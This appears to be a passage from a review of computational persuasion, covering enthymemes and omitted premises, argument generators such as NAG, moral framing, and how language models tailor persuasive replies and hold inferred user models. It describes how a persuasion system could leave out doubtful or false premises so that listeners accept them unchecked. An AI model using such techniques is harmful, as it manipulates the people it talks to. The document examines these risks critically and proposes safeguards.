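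The argument also fails the condition on the claim, because the danger is a good reason to stop smoking but no reason to think that this programme would help. A company selling a useless remedy could use the same frightening fact. To justify the appeal, the system would have to state the risk accurately and add evidence that people who join the programme are more likely to quit.

Ordinary readers are more lenient. Chen and Eger had 295 people in the United Kingdom and the United States rate 1,176 combinations of emotional arguments and background information. Language models had written or altered many of the texts. How justified people found an appeal depended most on whether it was socially acceptable and in proportion to the evidence. Whether the background supported the claim mattered least, perhaps partly because it did in most cases. When it did not, people still gave the appeal average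 ratings between 2.4 and 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings do not refute the condition that the claim must be supported, since people may overlook a gap in an argument because it moves them.

Stronger emotion usually did not make an appeal seem less justified. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that had the same background but differed in emotional strength, and the stronger argument was rated less justified in only 20.7% of them. When people found an appeal out of proportion, their ratings were lower if they cited an unreliable source than if they cited a small or unlikely risk. The requirements for a justified appeal also varied by emotion. Appeals to guilt depended mainly on proportion, perhaps because people want evidence of responsibility before they accept blame.

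A system could use such a test to screen its own arguments, but language models are not yet reliable enough to apply it alone. GPT-5.4-mini was fairly good at recognising how strong an emotional appeal was, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human labels. For whether the appeal was justified, the correlation was only 0.31, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.35. People found this hard too, and correlations between individual raters on the various scales were only 0.29 to 0.39, even after Chen and Eger had kept the three of every five whose judgements agreed best. For now, a model could flag strong appeals for a person, who could then check the evidence for the claim separately from the evidence for the emotion.

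## What the listener already knows and what can be left unsaid

After choosing an argument, a system must decide how much of it to say. Take the student who fears that giving up smoking will make them anxious, so that they eat less and lose weight. A full reply would be, "The programme includes free yoga classes. Yoga eases stress. When people are less stressed, they eat properly. So the programme will help you eat properly." This is tedious, and slightly insulting to someone who has just explained that stress puts them off their food. An adviser would more likely say, "The programme will help you eat properly, because it includes free yoga classes."

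The adviser's version is an enthymeme, and it works only if the student can supply the two missing premises. A student who has done yoga for years will supply them without noticing, but one who thinks of yoga as stretching may wonder what it has to do with food. A system that shortens its arguments must therefore estimate what the listener already knows, as well as what they believe and care about.

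### Dropping what both sides know

Hunter (2007), in *Real Arguments are Approximate Arguments*, describes how a speaker could do this. The speaker starts with a complete argument ⟨Φ, α⟩, whose premises Φ entail the claim α. They give each premise φ a number μ(φ) from 0 to 1 for how far they regard it as common knowledge between themselves and this listener. They then pick a threshold τ and state only the premises at or below it:

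Ψ = {φ ∈ Φ : μ(φ) ≤ τ}

Here is the yoga argument with invented estimates and a threshold of 0.7.

| Premise | Common-knowledge estimate | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| The programme includes free yoga classes | 0.2 | Yes |
| Yoga eases stress | 0.9 | No |
| When people are less stressed, they eat properly | 0.95 | No |

The result is the adviser's sentence. With a threshold of 0.92, the system would also explain that yoga eases stress, and with a threshold of 0.1 it would drop all three premises and state only the claim. The claim alone can be enough between people who share a lot of background. In Hunter's example, a husband in London in April tells his wife not to forget her umbrella, and she doesn't need to be told that showers are likely.

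These estimates are separate from the belief values in the user model. A student who has heard that yoga eases stress but thinks the claim is nonsense would follow the shortened argument and still reject it.

A threshold for each premise also doesn't control the chance that the listener understands the whole argument. Suppose the estimates are independent probabilities. If an argument has four premises at 0.8 each, the system drops them all, yet the chance that the listener knows all four is only about 41%. A safer rule would drop the best-known premises first and stop before the product of their estimates fell below some target. In the yoga example, the product for the two dropped premises is about 0.86.

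### How the listener fills the gap

The listener has to work backwards from the claim to premises that would make it follow, which is a form of abduction. In Hunter's account, the listener has their own estimates of what the two sides share. They look for premises that entail the claim when added to the stated ones, without contradicting them. If several sets of premises work, the listener sets aside any premises the sets have in common, finds the least familiar remaining premise in each, and prefers the set where that premise is most familiar.

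Hunter proves that the intended argument is among the listener's candidates if both sides have the same estimates and every estimate is 0 or 1. Even then, the listener may have other candidates. Mailly (2016), in *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision*, points out that decoding can fail because the speaker's estimates are wrong or the threshold is badly chosen.

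Suppose the system raises its estimate of the probability that the student knows about the free yoga classes from 0.2 to 0.8, because the programme's website mentions them. It then drops every premise and says only, "The programme will help you eat properly." But the student has never seen the website, so they cannot rebuild the argument.

In *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter (2008) let the listener query an argument they can't complete. The speaker then repeats the argument, adding one premise at a time until the listener can fill in the rest. The exchange always ends, because at worst the speaker states the full argument. However, the speaker chooses each extra premise by an arbitrary numbering, so the system might first explain that yoga eases stress, which would puzzle the student further. It would be better to add the premise that the system estimates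 the student is least likely to know.

After the dialogue, the speaker lowers the estimate for any premise they had to add. With a step of 0.1, the estimate for the yoga classes falls from 0.8 to 0.7, which is just low enough for the system to mention them next time. This makes sense for the next student, but the current student has now heard about the classes. Hunter's earlier paper suggests treating stated premises as shared from then on. A system could do both by keeping one estimate for people in general and another for the current listener.

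### Rebuilding the wrong argument

When the listener queries an argument, the system at least learns that something is missing. The listener may instead fill the gap with premises the system did not intend. Suppose the system returns to its original estimates and mentions the yoga classes, but the student is less sure that yoga eases stress than the system expects. The student can see two ways to complete the argument.

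| Completion | Missing premises, with the student's estimates | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Through stress** | Yoga eases stress (0.5); less stressed people eat properly (0.95) | 0.5 |
| **Through appetite** | Yoga gives people an appetite (0.8); people with an appetite eat properly (0.95) | 0.8 |

By Hunter's rule, the student assumes the system is talking about appetite. They can do this without agreeing, since Black and Hunter allow the shared stock to contain things a person does not believe. The student replies, "Exercise never makes me hungry," which is a reasonable objection to an argument the system did not make. A system with menus would probably not list this objection, and one that reads free text might start defending a claim about appetite.

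Hunter offers two measures of how far the listener's version differs from the intended one. Efficiency is the share of situations satisfying the intended premises that also satisfy the listener's premises. Adequacy is the share of situations satisfying the listener's premises that also satisfy the intended ones. In this example, the intended premises hold in two situations, one in which yoga gives the student an appetite and one in which it doesn't. Of these two, the student's version holds only in the first, so its efficiency is 1/2. By the same reasoning, its adequacy is also 1/2. Neither side can calculate these numbers during a conversation, because neither sees the other's full argument.

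Mailly's approach is more useful in practice. It separates attacks on what the speaker said from attacks on what the listener filled in, and treats the second kind as open to revision. A persuasion system could check objections the same way. If an objection doesn't contradict any premise of the intended argument, the system should state the premises it left out before defending the argument.

The mistake is harder to catch if the student accepts the argument about appetite. Black and Hunter's listener agrees as soon as they find any way to complete an argument, and the speaker then raises its estimates for the premises it left out. The system would become more confident that students know yoga eases stress, even though this student was thinking about appetite.

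People can also leave the claim unsaid. Mailly repeats an example from Black and Hunter in which someone says that John has bought *The Times*. The listener might conclude that John has a copy of the newspaper or that he owns the company.

### Choosing between reconstructions

A computer that interprets a listener's enthymemes has to work out what the listener left unsaid. *An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a reconstructed argument. They cover whether the premises entail the claim, whether they are consistent, whether any are unnecessary, how many of the original premises are kept, how similar the new premises are to the old, how detailed they are, and whether the levels of confidence stay stable.

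One example is an argument that Bob is happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and has people around him who seem to love him. One reconstruction keeps only the premise that Bob is a researcher and adds that researchers are generally happy. Another keeps the premises that he makes people happy and that people around him seem to love him, and adds that giving and receiving love often makes people happy.

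The interpretation about love keeps more of what the speaker said, but the one about research does better on a strict test of entailment, which requires the premises to match the speaker's confidence in the claim exactly. In the logic Ben-Naim and colleagues use for the example, a conclusion is as certain as its least certain premise. The speaker is 0.7 confident that Bob is happy. The premises about research give 0.7, while those about love give 0.8 and fail. Few listeners would reject an interpretation for supporting the claim too strongly, so a system would need a way to weigh the two criteria against each other.

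A program would also need a source for the missing premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) notes that logic-based methods assume a knowledge base that already contains them. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, instead generate them with a language model. A program may also fail to match words with the same meaning, such as "dad" and "father", so Hunter (2022), in *Understanding Enthymemes in Deductive Argumentation Using Semantic Distance Measures*, lets it substitute terms that are close in meaning.

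### A shortened syllogism or an argument from shared opinion

All of these methods treat an enthymeme as a valid argument with a piece missing, but philosophers disagree about whether this is correct. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) traces the traditional definition to a passage in Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* that describes the enthymeme as an incomplete syllogism. In 1994 Myles Burnyeat argued that early commentators may have altered the passage. On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle meant an argument addressed to a particular audience and built on its opinions. The yoga argument would then be an enthymeme because it relies on things the student already accepts, and its brevity would be a side effect.

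One objection to the traditional view is that anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, so is the claim", so validity cannot show that a reconstruction is faithful to what the speaker meant. Adding a premise to make an argument valid can also commit the speaker to more than they meant. A logic page from Lander University discusses the saying "America is great because she is good", which becomes valid with the premise that all good nations are great. The speaker might mean only that goodness tends to make a nation great, and an opponent who attacked the universal premise would then be attacking a straw man.

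*Enthymemes, Common Knowledge, and Plausible Inference* (Walton, 2001) therefore gives a larger role to plausible reasoning from knowledge of how familiar situations usually go. Such reasoning suits the yoga example because yoga eases stress for many people but not everyone.

Philosophers also disagree about why listeners usually understand enthymemes. A common answer is that listeners are charitable and look for premises that make the argument a good one. Paglieri and Woods, in *Enthymematic parsimony*, argue that people are instead economising, using no more resources than their goals require. This matters for a system that interprets its listener, because a charitable interpretation might attribute a sophisticated worry to the student when they have a simple one, and the system would then answer the wrong worry.

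Hunter's account draws on both traditions, taking its test of completeness from logic but basing the choice of what to say on the audience. Fitting the argument to the audience matters more for persuasion, because a listener who accepts that yoga usually helps has enough reason to try a class, even without proof.

### How often premises are missing, and whether readers agree on them

Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three people annotate each of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines or immigration. About a third of the tweets contained an enthymeme, and in 87.5% of those the missing part was a premise, not the conclusion.

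This figure understates the share of tweets that leave something out, because annotators counted a gap only if the missing statement took a side on one of the two topics. They would have ignored a neutral premise like "yoga eases stress". The figure also doesn't describe Twitter as a whole, because the tweets came from a collection the researchers had balanced for another feature.

Annotators agreed moderately on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, with a score of 0.516 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement varied widely between batches, mostly depending on who was annotating. Annotators agreed less on what the missing premise was, because two of them could both say that a premise was missing but have different ones in mind. One tweet accused officials of using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that such conduct is an outrage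 and calls for action, another supplied a premise about a hidden agenda of control, and a third saw no enthymeme at all.

Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019), in *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, studied what arguments leave unsaid. Two trained annotators read 719 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts and wrote down the knowledge that connected each pair. The researchers measured how close the two annotators' words were in meaning and judged the agreement sufficient. But the measure ignores common function words, so it could probably miss the difference between "yoga eases stress" and "yoga does not ease stress".

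In the final version of these annotations, 84% of the added clauses were general statements about kinds of things, such as "Mistakes don't lead to solutions", compared with 64% of the clauses in the texts themselves. This fits the yoga example, where only the specific fact about the programme is stated and the general facts go unsaid. A designer without data on a listener could start with high estimates for well-known generalisations and low ones for details of the service.

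Some gaps weaken an argument. In *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) created examples by deleting important sentences from essays by learners of English. One learner wrote that society now considers smoking wrong and that this is why governments are banning it in restaurants. The sentence deleted from between these two points said that smoking is unhealthy for everyone. Human judges found the shortened arguments about as natural as the originals, so a text can lose an important reason without looking incomplete. Because a program made the gaps, the collection of 40,089 examples can't show how often people leave them.

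Detecting natural enthymemes is still difficult for software. Pastor and Oostdijk's best model found 71% of the enthymemes in a test set of 149 tweets, and 54% of the tweets it flagged contained one. The model learned from the annotators' disagreements as well as their majority labels. A version that learned only from the majority labels found 61%, but the difference is only about five tweets.

These studies probably make the task look harder than it is in a conversation. The annotators read strangers' tweets without the thread, while the student knows what they just said about stress and can ask what the system means. Still, if trained readers often supply different premises, a system should not assume that a listener who agrees has understood the argument as intended.

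### Leaving out a weak premise

A speaker may also omit a premise because listeners would reject it if it were stated. Pastor and Oostdijk discuss someone who refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The argument depends on the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility. A reader who already fears this will fill in the premise, and because the text never states it, nothing prompts them to check it.

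The linguist Anne Reboul has suggested that people believe unstated premises more readily because they work them out themselves and experience them as their own. Pastor and Oostdijk also report a study of Italian political slogans by Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues. Voters mostly did not challenge the implied claims that the Left would open the borders or tax property, but the same claims met immediate resistance in pilot versions that stated them outright. An experiment that randomly assigned people to implicit and explicit versions of the same argument would be stronger evidence.

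Hunter's rule offers some protection against this if the estimates are honest, because a disputed premise is not common knowledge and the speaker has to state it. The frightening appeal "Smoking will kill you, so join our programme" depends on the premise that the programme helps people quit. A student who has never heard of the programme can't know that, so the system would have to state it, and the student could ask for evidence.

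A system that chooses its wording to maximise predicted acceptance will instead tend to leave out the premise if the student would doubt it on hearing it, even if the system estimates that the premise is unlikely to be common knowledge. To prevent this, a designer could let the system omit a premise only if the listener would probably accept it when stated. Some listeners already believe the infertility claim, though, so someone would also have to check that the premise is true.

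## Turning logical arguments into natural language

Once a system has decided what to leave unsaid, it still has to turn formulas into sentences. The yoga argument needs only three letters. Let y stand for "the programme includes free yoga classes", s for "your stress will ease" and e for "you will eat properly". The full argument is then

{y, y → s, s → e} ⊢ e

Each arrow means "if … then", and the symbol before the last letter means that the claim follows from the premises. To turn this notation into text, a generator selects premises, orders them, joins them with connectives, chooses the words, and checks that the text still makes the same argument.

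### One argument, two wordings

Suppose two students both fear that stress will make them lose their appetite. Ana has exams soon and has never tried yoga. Ben has done yoga for years and is short of money. The system could tell Ana, "The programme includes free yoga classes. Yoga eases stress, so the classes will help you eat properly." It could tell Ben, "The programme will help you eat properly, because it includes yoga classes that you don't have to pay for."

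The threshold rule for omitting premises explains the first difference, since only Ben is likely to know that yoga eases stress. Longer arguments need more cutting. The system in Reed's *Building Monologue* first collects every line of support it can find and then keeps only the strongest. Its standard is particularly strict for replies to objections, because earlier psychological research found that a weak reply usually harms the case it is meant to defend.

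The order also differs. In *Persuasion as a Form of Inter-Agent Negotiation*, Reed, Long and colleagues put the conclusion first when the premises are examples or the conclusion is deliberately provocative, and last when the argument is long, complex or not very convincing. If the listener still isn't convinced, the speaker can add more premises. Ana has more reason to doubt the argument, so she hears the conclusion last. Rules like these draw on rhetoric textbooks, psychological research and a study of real arguments, according to *Content Ordering in the Generation of Persuasive Discourse* (Reed and Long, 1997).

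The order of the reason and conclusion determines the connective, with "so" before a conclusion and "because" before a reason. Reed can also derive some connectives from the form of the inference. For example, "but" often marks an argument that rejects an idea because its consequence is false, as in "If the programme were useless, students would drop out, but they stay, so it isn't useless."

Framing is the riskiest step. Ben's version emphasizes the cost, which was already in the premise. For Ana, who has exams on her mind, a system might write "Yoga eases exam stress". This adds a claim, because yoga could relieve everyday tension and do little for someone with an exam the next morning. The final check is therefore more important for a generator that adapts its wording to the listener than for one that doesn't.

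### An early generator with two sets of beliefs

*Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) described a system called NAG, short for "Nice Argument Generator". It had two Bayesian networks, one for its own beliefs and one for the listener's. An argument was "nice" if it would persuade the listener and was also sound according to the system's own beliefs. NAG received a claim to argue for and a target range of belief for each network, such as 0.5 to 0.6.

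NAG built its argument in cycles, collecting evidence that appeared in both networks and recalculating the belief in the claim in each. If either belief fell outside its target range, NAG searched for more evidence. In one example, it argued that a large, iridium-rich asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. After the first cycle, the only starting point the listener already accepted was a widespread iridium deposit from that time, which was not enough. In the second cycle, NAG linked the impact to a sudden cooling of the climate, and so to the extinction of the dinosaurs and the spread of giant sequoias, which brought both beliefs into range. It then removed evidence the argument didn't need, including a giant crater in the Gulf of Mexico.

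NAG's network for the system's own beliefs is a safeguard that the fees system lacks, because the fees system's reward depends only on predictions about the listener. NAG's premises had to be acceptable to both sides. *Persuasion Monologue* (Reed and Long, 1997) is more permissive and allows a speaker to rely on anything the listener is thought to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it. Its example is Alan Turing, who answered a religious objection to thinking machines from religious premises that he considered dubious. Turing openly stated his doubts, but a persuasion system following the same rule might not. NAG's rule can't correct errors in the beliefs its designers give it, but it at least prevents the system from using a premise it has recorded as false.

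McConachy, Korb and Zukerman, in *Deciding What Not to Say*, gave NAG three ways to order an argument. By default, it went from the premises to the claim. If denying the claim would make something the listener firmly believes very unlikely, it argued by contradiction. It could also start by supposing that the claim was true and show that this would explain a surprising fact. For this, it required

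P(premise | claim) − P(premise | not claim) > threshold

In one example, an invented country called Phobos has bought more polonium and uranium. Polonium has few uses, one of which is in nuclear weapons, so a weapons programme would explain purchases that are otherwise unlikely. Such arguments can impress people more than they should, because a claim can explain a fact well and still be improbable. NAG reduced this risk by continuing to check that belief in the claim stayed within both target ranges. When it had several independent lines of support, it put the strongest last, on the theory that people are most influenced by what they hear last.

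At this stage, the researchers still wrote the English by hand. In *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues added a grammar that chose connectives based on patterns in the probabilities. If one fact counted against the conclusion but the evidence overall supported it, the grammar used "although" or "despite". Another pattern covered competing explanations. For example, if the grass is wet, learning that the sprinklers were on last night makes rain a less likely explanation, so the sentence would begin "Given that the grass is wet".

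This version of NAG was tested on an invented murder case in which Itchy is suspected of killing Scratchy. One of its arguments concluded that "the very probable lack of opportunity to murder Scratchy implies Itchy's very probable innocence". The English is awkward, but the wording is unusually easy to trace, because each "very probable" and the choice of "implies" correspond to numbers in the system's network. If NAG couldn't make a good enough case for a claim, it also tried arguing for the opposite, which a system with a fixed persuasion goal would not do.

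The evidence that NAG persuaded anyone is weak. In an online test with 32 people, 58% of those who had been undecided or wrong about the asteroid claim came to accept it, but there was no comparison group. Only one of the four beliefs that Zukerman and colleagues measured changed by a statistically significant amount, the belief that asteroids contain a lot of iridium. NAG had taken this fact from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, so the clearest effect may have come from supplying the fact and not from the reasoning built on it. In the murder case, 16 people read an argument for Itchy's innocence and could then ask NAG to add, remove or reconsider parts of it. Their average belief that he was guilty fell from 41% after reading the argument to 36% after exploring it, which was not a statistically significant change.

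People also had to build NAG's networks by hand and write a phrase for every proposition. The grammar only joined these phrases.

### Stored arguments and generated ones

The chatbots in the trials described earlier use stored arguments written by people instead of generating text. The fees system had 146 arguments, and the later chatbot that let people type freely had 1,288. Storing arguments lets designers read every sentence before a listener does, but the system can tailor only by choosing among these arguments. To offer a separate version of each argument for five kinds of listener, the designers of the fees system would have had to write 730 texts.

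In *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to generate the variation automatically. They used 51,470 claims by 5,189 members of debate.org, where people could also state whether they were for or against 48 controversial issues, such as abortion and the death penalty. These stances served as a rough record of each person's beliefs.

The researchers built two generators. One was a neural network that learned to take a topic and a list of stances and produce the kind of claim made by a person with those stances. The other used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which they trained further on about 400,000 arguments. As GPT-2 wrote, an algorithm made it more likely to choose words typical of the person's side on each issue.

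For someone who supported environmental protection, the steered GPT-2 generated the claim that whaling does great harm to the environment. Without steering, it generated the claim that whaling is a sport. The steered output also included the false claim that the captured animals are eaten alive. Steering affected the vocabulary, and no part of the system checked the facts.

In the main human test, readers saw 90 claims from each source and tried to work out the author's stance on a related issue. The table shows how often most readers got it right or wrong. In the remaining cases, they could not decide.

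| Source of the claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 without steering** | 44% | 34% |
| **GPT-2 with automatic word lists** | 37% | 32% |
| **GPT-2 with hand-cleaned word lists** | 45% | 26% |
| **The original human authors** | 42% | 30% |

Steering with the automatic word lists made the stance harder to recognise, probably because the lists were poor. On average, only 40% of the words in the lists for supporters of an issue, and 28% in those for opponents, were relevant and on the correct side. The cleaned lists reduced wrong guesses by only about seven claims compared with no steering. The test also seems not to have been very sensitive, since it was often unclear from people's own claims what they believed.

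The generators learned what someone with certain beliefs would say, but the researchers did not also test whether these arguments would convince such a person. For example, a smoker might well say that cigarettes help them relax, but a stop-smoking system should not repeat this to them.

### Framing arguments by moral values

In *The Moral Debater*, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) asked members of the intended audience to judge the arguments. They relied on moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgements by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five and lean somewhat towards the other three.

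One system extended Project Debater, IBM's automated debater, and built speeches mostly from existing sentences. It searched 400 million news articles for sentences on a topic, and a classifier labelled the moral concerns in each sentence. The system kept the sentences that matched the requested concerns and side, then grouped them by theme into a short speech.

The classifier was the weak point. The researchers trained it on examples that a program had labelled based on key concepts in the text. When two of them checked 100 of these labels, they agreed that the label was correct in only 44 cases.

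The system produced 60 arguments on ten topics, with three versions for each side. One version focused on care and fairness, another focused on loyalty, authority and purity, and the third had no moral filter. Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the three versions, with 1 as the best rank, by how effectively each challenged or strengthened their view.

| Average rank | Liberals | Conservatives |
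|---|---|---|
| **Care and fairness** | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| **Loyalty, authority and purity** | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| **No moral filter** | 2.03 | 2.13 |

Both groups preferred care and fairness, conservatives more strongly. On these results, a system that tailored its framing to each listener's politics would have done worse than one that gave everyone the same version.

But the experiment hardly tested the conservative framing, because the arguments meant to emphasise loyalty, authority and purity raised these concerns about as often as the unfiltered arguments did. Two of the researchers marked the moral concerns they found in the finished arguments. Loyalty, authority and purity made up 66% of them in the version meant to emphasise these concerns, 68% in the version with no filter, and 47% in the care-and-fairness version.

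Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that, with three people in each group, the results are weak evidence about liberals or conservatives in general. Participants judged which arguments were more effective, but the study did not test whether any argument changed their minds. Larger trials of moral reframing give better evidence on that question. The study did show that software could produce arguments with a chosen moral emphasis, at least for care and fairness, without making them noticeably worse.

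### From sentences back to formulas

A current language model could replace NAG's grammar and hand-written phrases. A designer could give it the premises, their order and a description of Ana or Ben, and ask for two sentences. The English would be much better, but nothing would tie each word to a formula the way NAG's grammar did. To check whether the text preserves the logic, a system has to translate it back into formulas.

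*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, by Feng and Hunter, describes a way to do this. Given a premise and a claim, their software takes five steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes one to three short statements that lead from the premise to the claim.
2. A parser converts each sentence into a meaning graph, which links concepts by their roles, such as who does an action and what they do it to.
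3. A translator turns the graph into a formula made of small statements joined by "and" and "not".
4. Two other models compare the small statements. One treats statements as the same if their meanings are close enough, and the other marks contradictions.
5. A solver looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. If there is none, the claim follows.

In one example, the premise is "A tiger is walking in the cage" and the claim is "A tiger is moving". The parser splits the premise into two statements, that the tiger walks and that the walking is in the cage. It finds one statement in the claim, that the tiger moves. Walking and moving score 0.85 for similarity, above the threshold of 0.6, so the software gives both the same letter. The premise becomes x₁ ∧ x₂ and the claim becomes x₁. The solver then checks whether the premise can be true while the claim is false,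 written x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₁. This is impossible, so the claim follows from the premise. If the claim were that the tiger is sleeping, the second model would mark a contradiction and the claim would become ¬x₁.

Feng and Hunter tested the software on two datasets. ARCT contains arguments with a missing premise. In one, the writer looks forward to reading comments and concludes that comment sections have not failed. The missing premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work. ANLI contains short stories with a gap. In one story, Jane teaches piano and spent the morning with coffee and a book. The missing piece is that none of her students had a lesson that day.

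For 250 examples from each dataset, they measured how often the software judged that the claim followed.

| Premises added to the stated one | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| **The dataset's own missing premise** | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| **One generated statement** | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| **Two generated statements** | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| **Three generated statements** | 71.6% | 56.0% |

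The generated statements helped the software connect the premise to the claim. But the first row is worrying because the software classified the ending as following from the beginning in half of the ANLI stories with nothing in between, even though the dataset is designed to leave something out. Supplying the correct explanation raised the figure by only 2.4 points. The table also covers only cases in which "follows" was the right answer, so a program that always gave this answer would score 100%.

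A second test included misleading statements, with equal numbers of each kind in nearly every condition. It used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With three generated statements, the best scores for recognising that a claim followed were 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. Always answering "follows" would score 0.67. The software was somewhat better at recognising that a claim did not follow, scoring 0.75 and 0.72, compared with 0.67 for always giving that answer. These scores are the best from a range of thresholds tried on the same examples, so they probably overstate the software's performance. Feng and Hunter aimed to measure the effect of adding more steps and do not claim to compete with the best classifiers.

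### Checking that a rewording keeps the argument

A generator could use the same method to check its own text, running three tests with the solver. The first is whether the premises it was supposed to state follow from the new wording. If they don't, the rewording has lost something. The second is whether everything in the new wording follows from the original argument. If it doesn't, the rewording has added something. The third is whether the claim follows from the new wording together with the unstated premises.

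"Yoga eases exam stress" should fail the second test, because exams are not part of the original argument. A friendlier version for Ana should fail it too: "You'll meet lovely people at our free yoga classes, so the programme will help you eat properly." This version reads smoothly, but it drops the premise about stress, so it would also fail the first test.

Suppose the language model reverses one premise and writes, "Yoga eases stress, and people who eat properly are less stressed. So the programme will help you eat properly." The original premise, s → e, has become e → s, a change that a listener could easily miss. The solver would find a case where y and s are true but e is false, so the claim no longer follows.

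Feng and Hunter's software would probably accept an argument that reverses an "if … then" claim, because its formulas contain only "and" and "not" and don't represent such claims as rules. It breaks "less stressed people eat properly" and "people who eat properly are less stressed" into much the same small statements about people, stress and eating. For the same reason, it may treat "if you go to the classes, you will eat properly" as already containing the statement that you will eat properly, whether or not you go.

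These meaning graphs also leave out tense and do not distinguish singular from plural. "The programme included free yoga classes" and "The programme includes free yoga classes" therefore get the same formula, though the difference would matter to a student if the classes ended last year. The formulas can also misrepresent negation. In one of Feng and Hunter's examples, the formula for "The boy does not want to go" means that the boy wants not to go.

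Changing the similarity threshold would not fix these errors, since they arise before the comparison. It would only trade one kind of mistake for another. The check might reject "yoga reduces tension" as a paraphrase of "yoga eases stress" if the threshold is strict, or accept "yoga eases back pain" if it is loose.

Instead of using a parser, a designer could use a language model to check whether two versions make the same argument. This would probably handle tense and reversed conditions better. But the checker might miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text, much as the models' judgments of the Reddit replies matched one another more than they matched people's. With Feng and Hunter's method, a person can inspect the formulas and see which match produced the wrong answer.

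## How language models adapt to a listener

Suppose the student types, "I'd like to quit smoking, but I'm scared of putting on weight." The fees system could respond only if its designers had listed that worry on a menu and written a reply. A language model bases each message on the whole conversation, so its reply will probably address weight even though nobody has built it a user model. Developers can tailor the replies further by giving the model information about the listener, either in the conversation or during training.

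### Adding information about the listener

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried three ways of doing this in political conversations with British adults. The simplest was to add the information to the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. The prompt included the participant's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and their own explanation of it. For the student, this might be "Willingness to join the programme: 30. Reason: worried about gaining weight." The reply does not show how much of this information the model used.

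The second way was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples. The researchers used about 9,000 conversations that had been especially persuasive. Around half included the participant's opinion, their explanation of it and nine other details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. The resulting model imitates what worked with similar people. It can also wrongly link an argument to a type of person, because an argument that persuaded a young left-wing voter might have persuaded anyone else just as well.

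The third way was a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far and, about half the time, the same details about the participant. At each turn the persuader wrote 12 or 20 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The fees system also scores its options, but its designers can check whether a reply scored well because of the listener's predicted belief or their concerns, while a reward model produces only a single number with no reasons. Scoring also makes little difference when the replies are all alike.

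With all three methods, the information about the participant added less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect.

### Inferring traits from what the listener writes

A model can also pick up on cues that nobody pointed out. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, gave three older language models posts from ChangeMyView, followed by the line "You have one chance to change my view." They used classifiers to label the posts and replies with nine social intents, such as sharing knowledge, showing support or expressing conflict. The models' replies tended to match the intent of the post. GPT-3.5's replies matched it more closely than the human replies that had changed the poster's mind.

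Nearly all of these replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". These expressions of trust are not tailoring, though they can look like it, because nearly every poster received them.

Other systems record what they infer about the listener. The system in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) estimates the listener's personality after every turn and stores it as 81 numbers. A separate network uses these numbers and the conversation to choose the next persuasion strategy. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) instead has a language model describe the listener's belief in one line. For the student, it might write, "Wants to quit but thinks that quitting causes weight gain." The student could read and correct that line, which would be much harder with 81 numbers.

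### The user model inside a language model

If a system keeps no written record of the listener, the closest thing to a user model is in the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers use probes to look for the listener's traits in these numbers. A typical probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the listener has a given trait.

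*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes of this kind on Llama-2, each taking 5,120 of the model's internal activations as input. After the user's last message, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe at its last word. The best probes identified the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy.

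This evidence is weaker than it seems because a successful probe might be detecting the wording of the user's messages rather than a conclusion the model had drawn about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a simple classifier did almost as well as the probe, with 91% to 98% accuracy, using only the words and letter patterns in those messages and no language model. The conversations were synthetic, and their wording revealed the answers.

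Editing the activations is a better test, because a real user model should affect what the language model does. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed the activations of three small models into 128 numbers. They trained the compression so that a second copy of the model, given these numbers but not the conversation, would answer questions about the user as the first copy did. They could then edit the numbers, for example to change the model's representation of the user from male to female.

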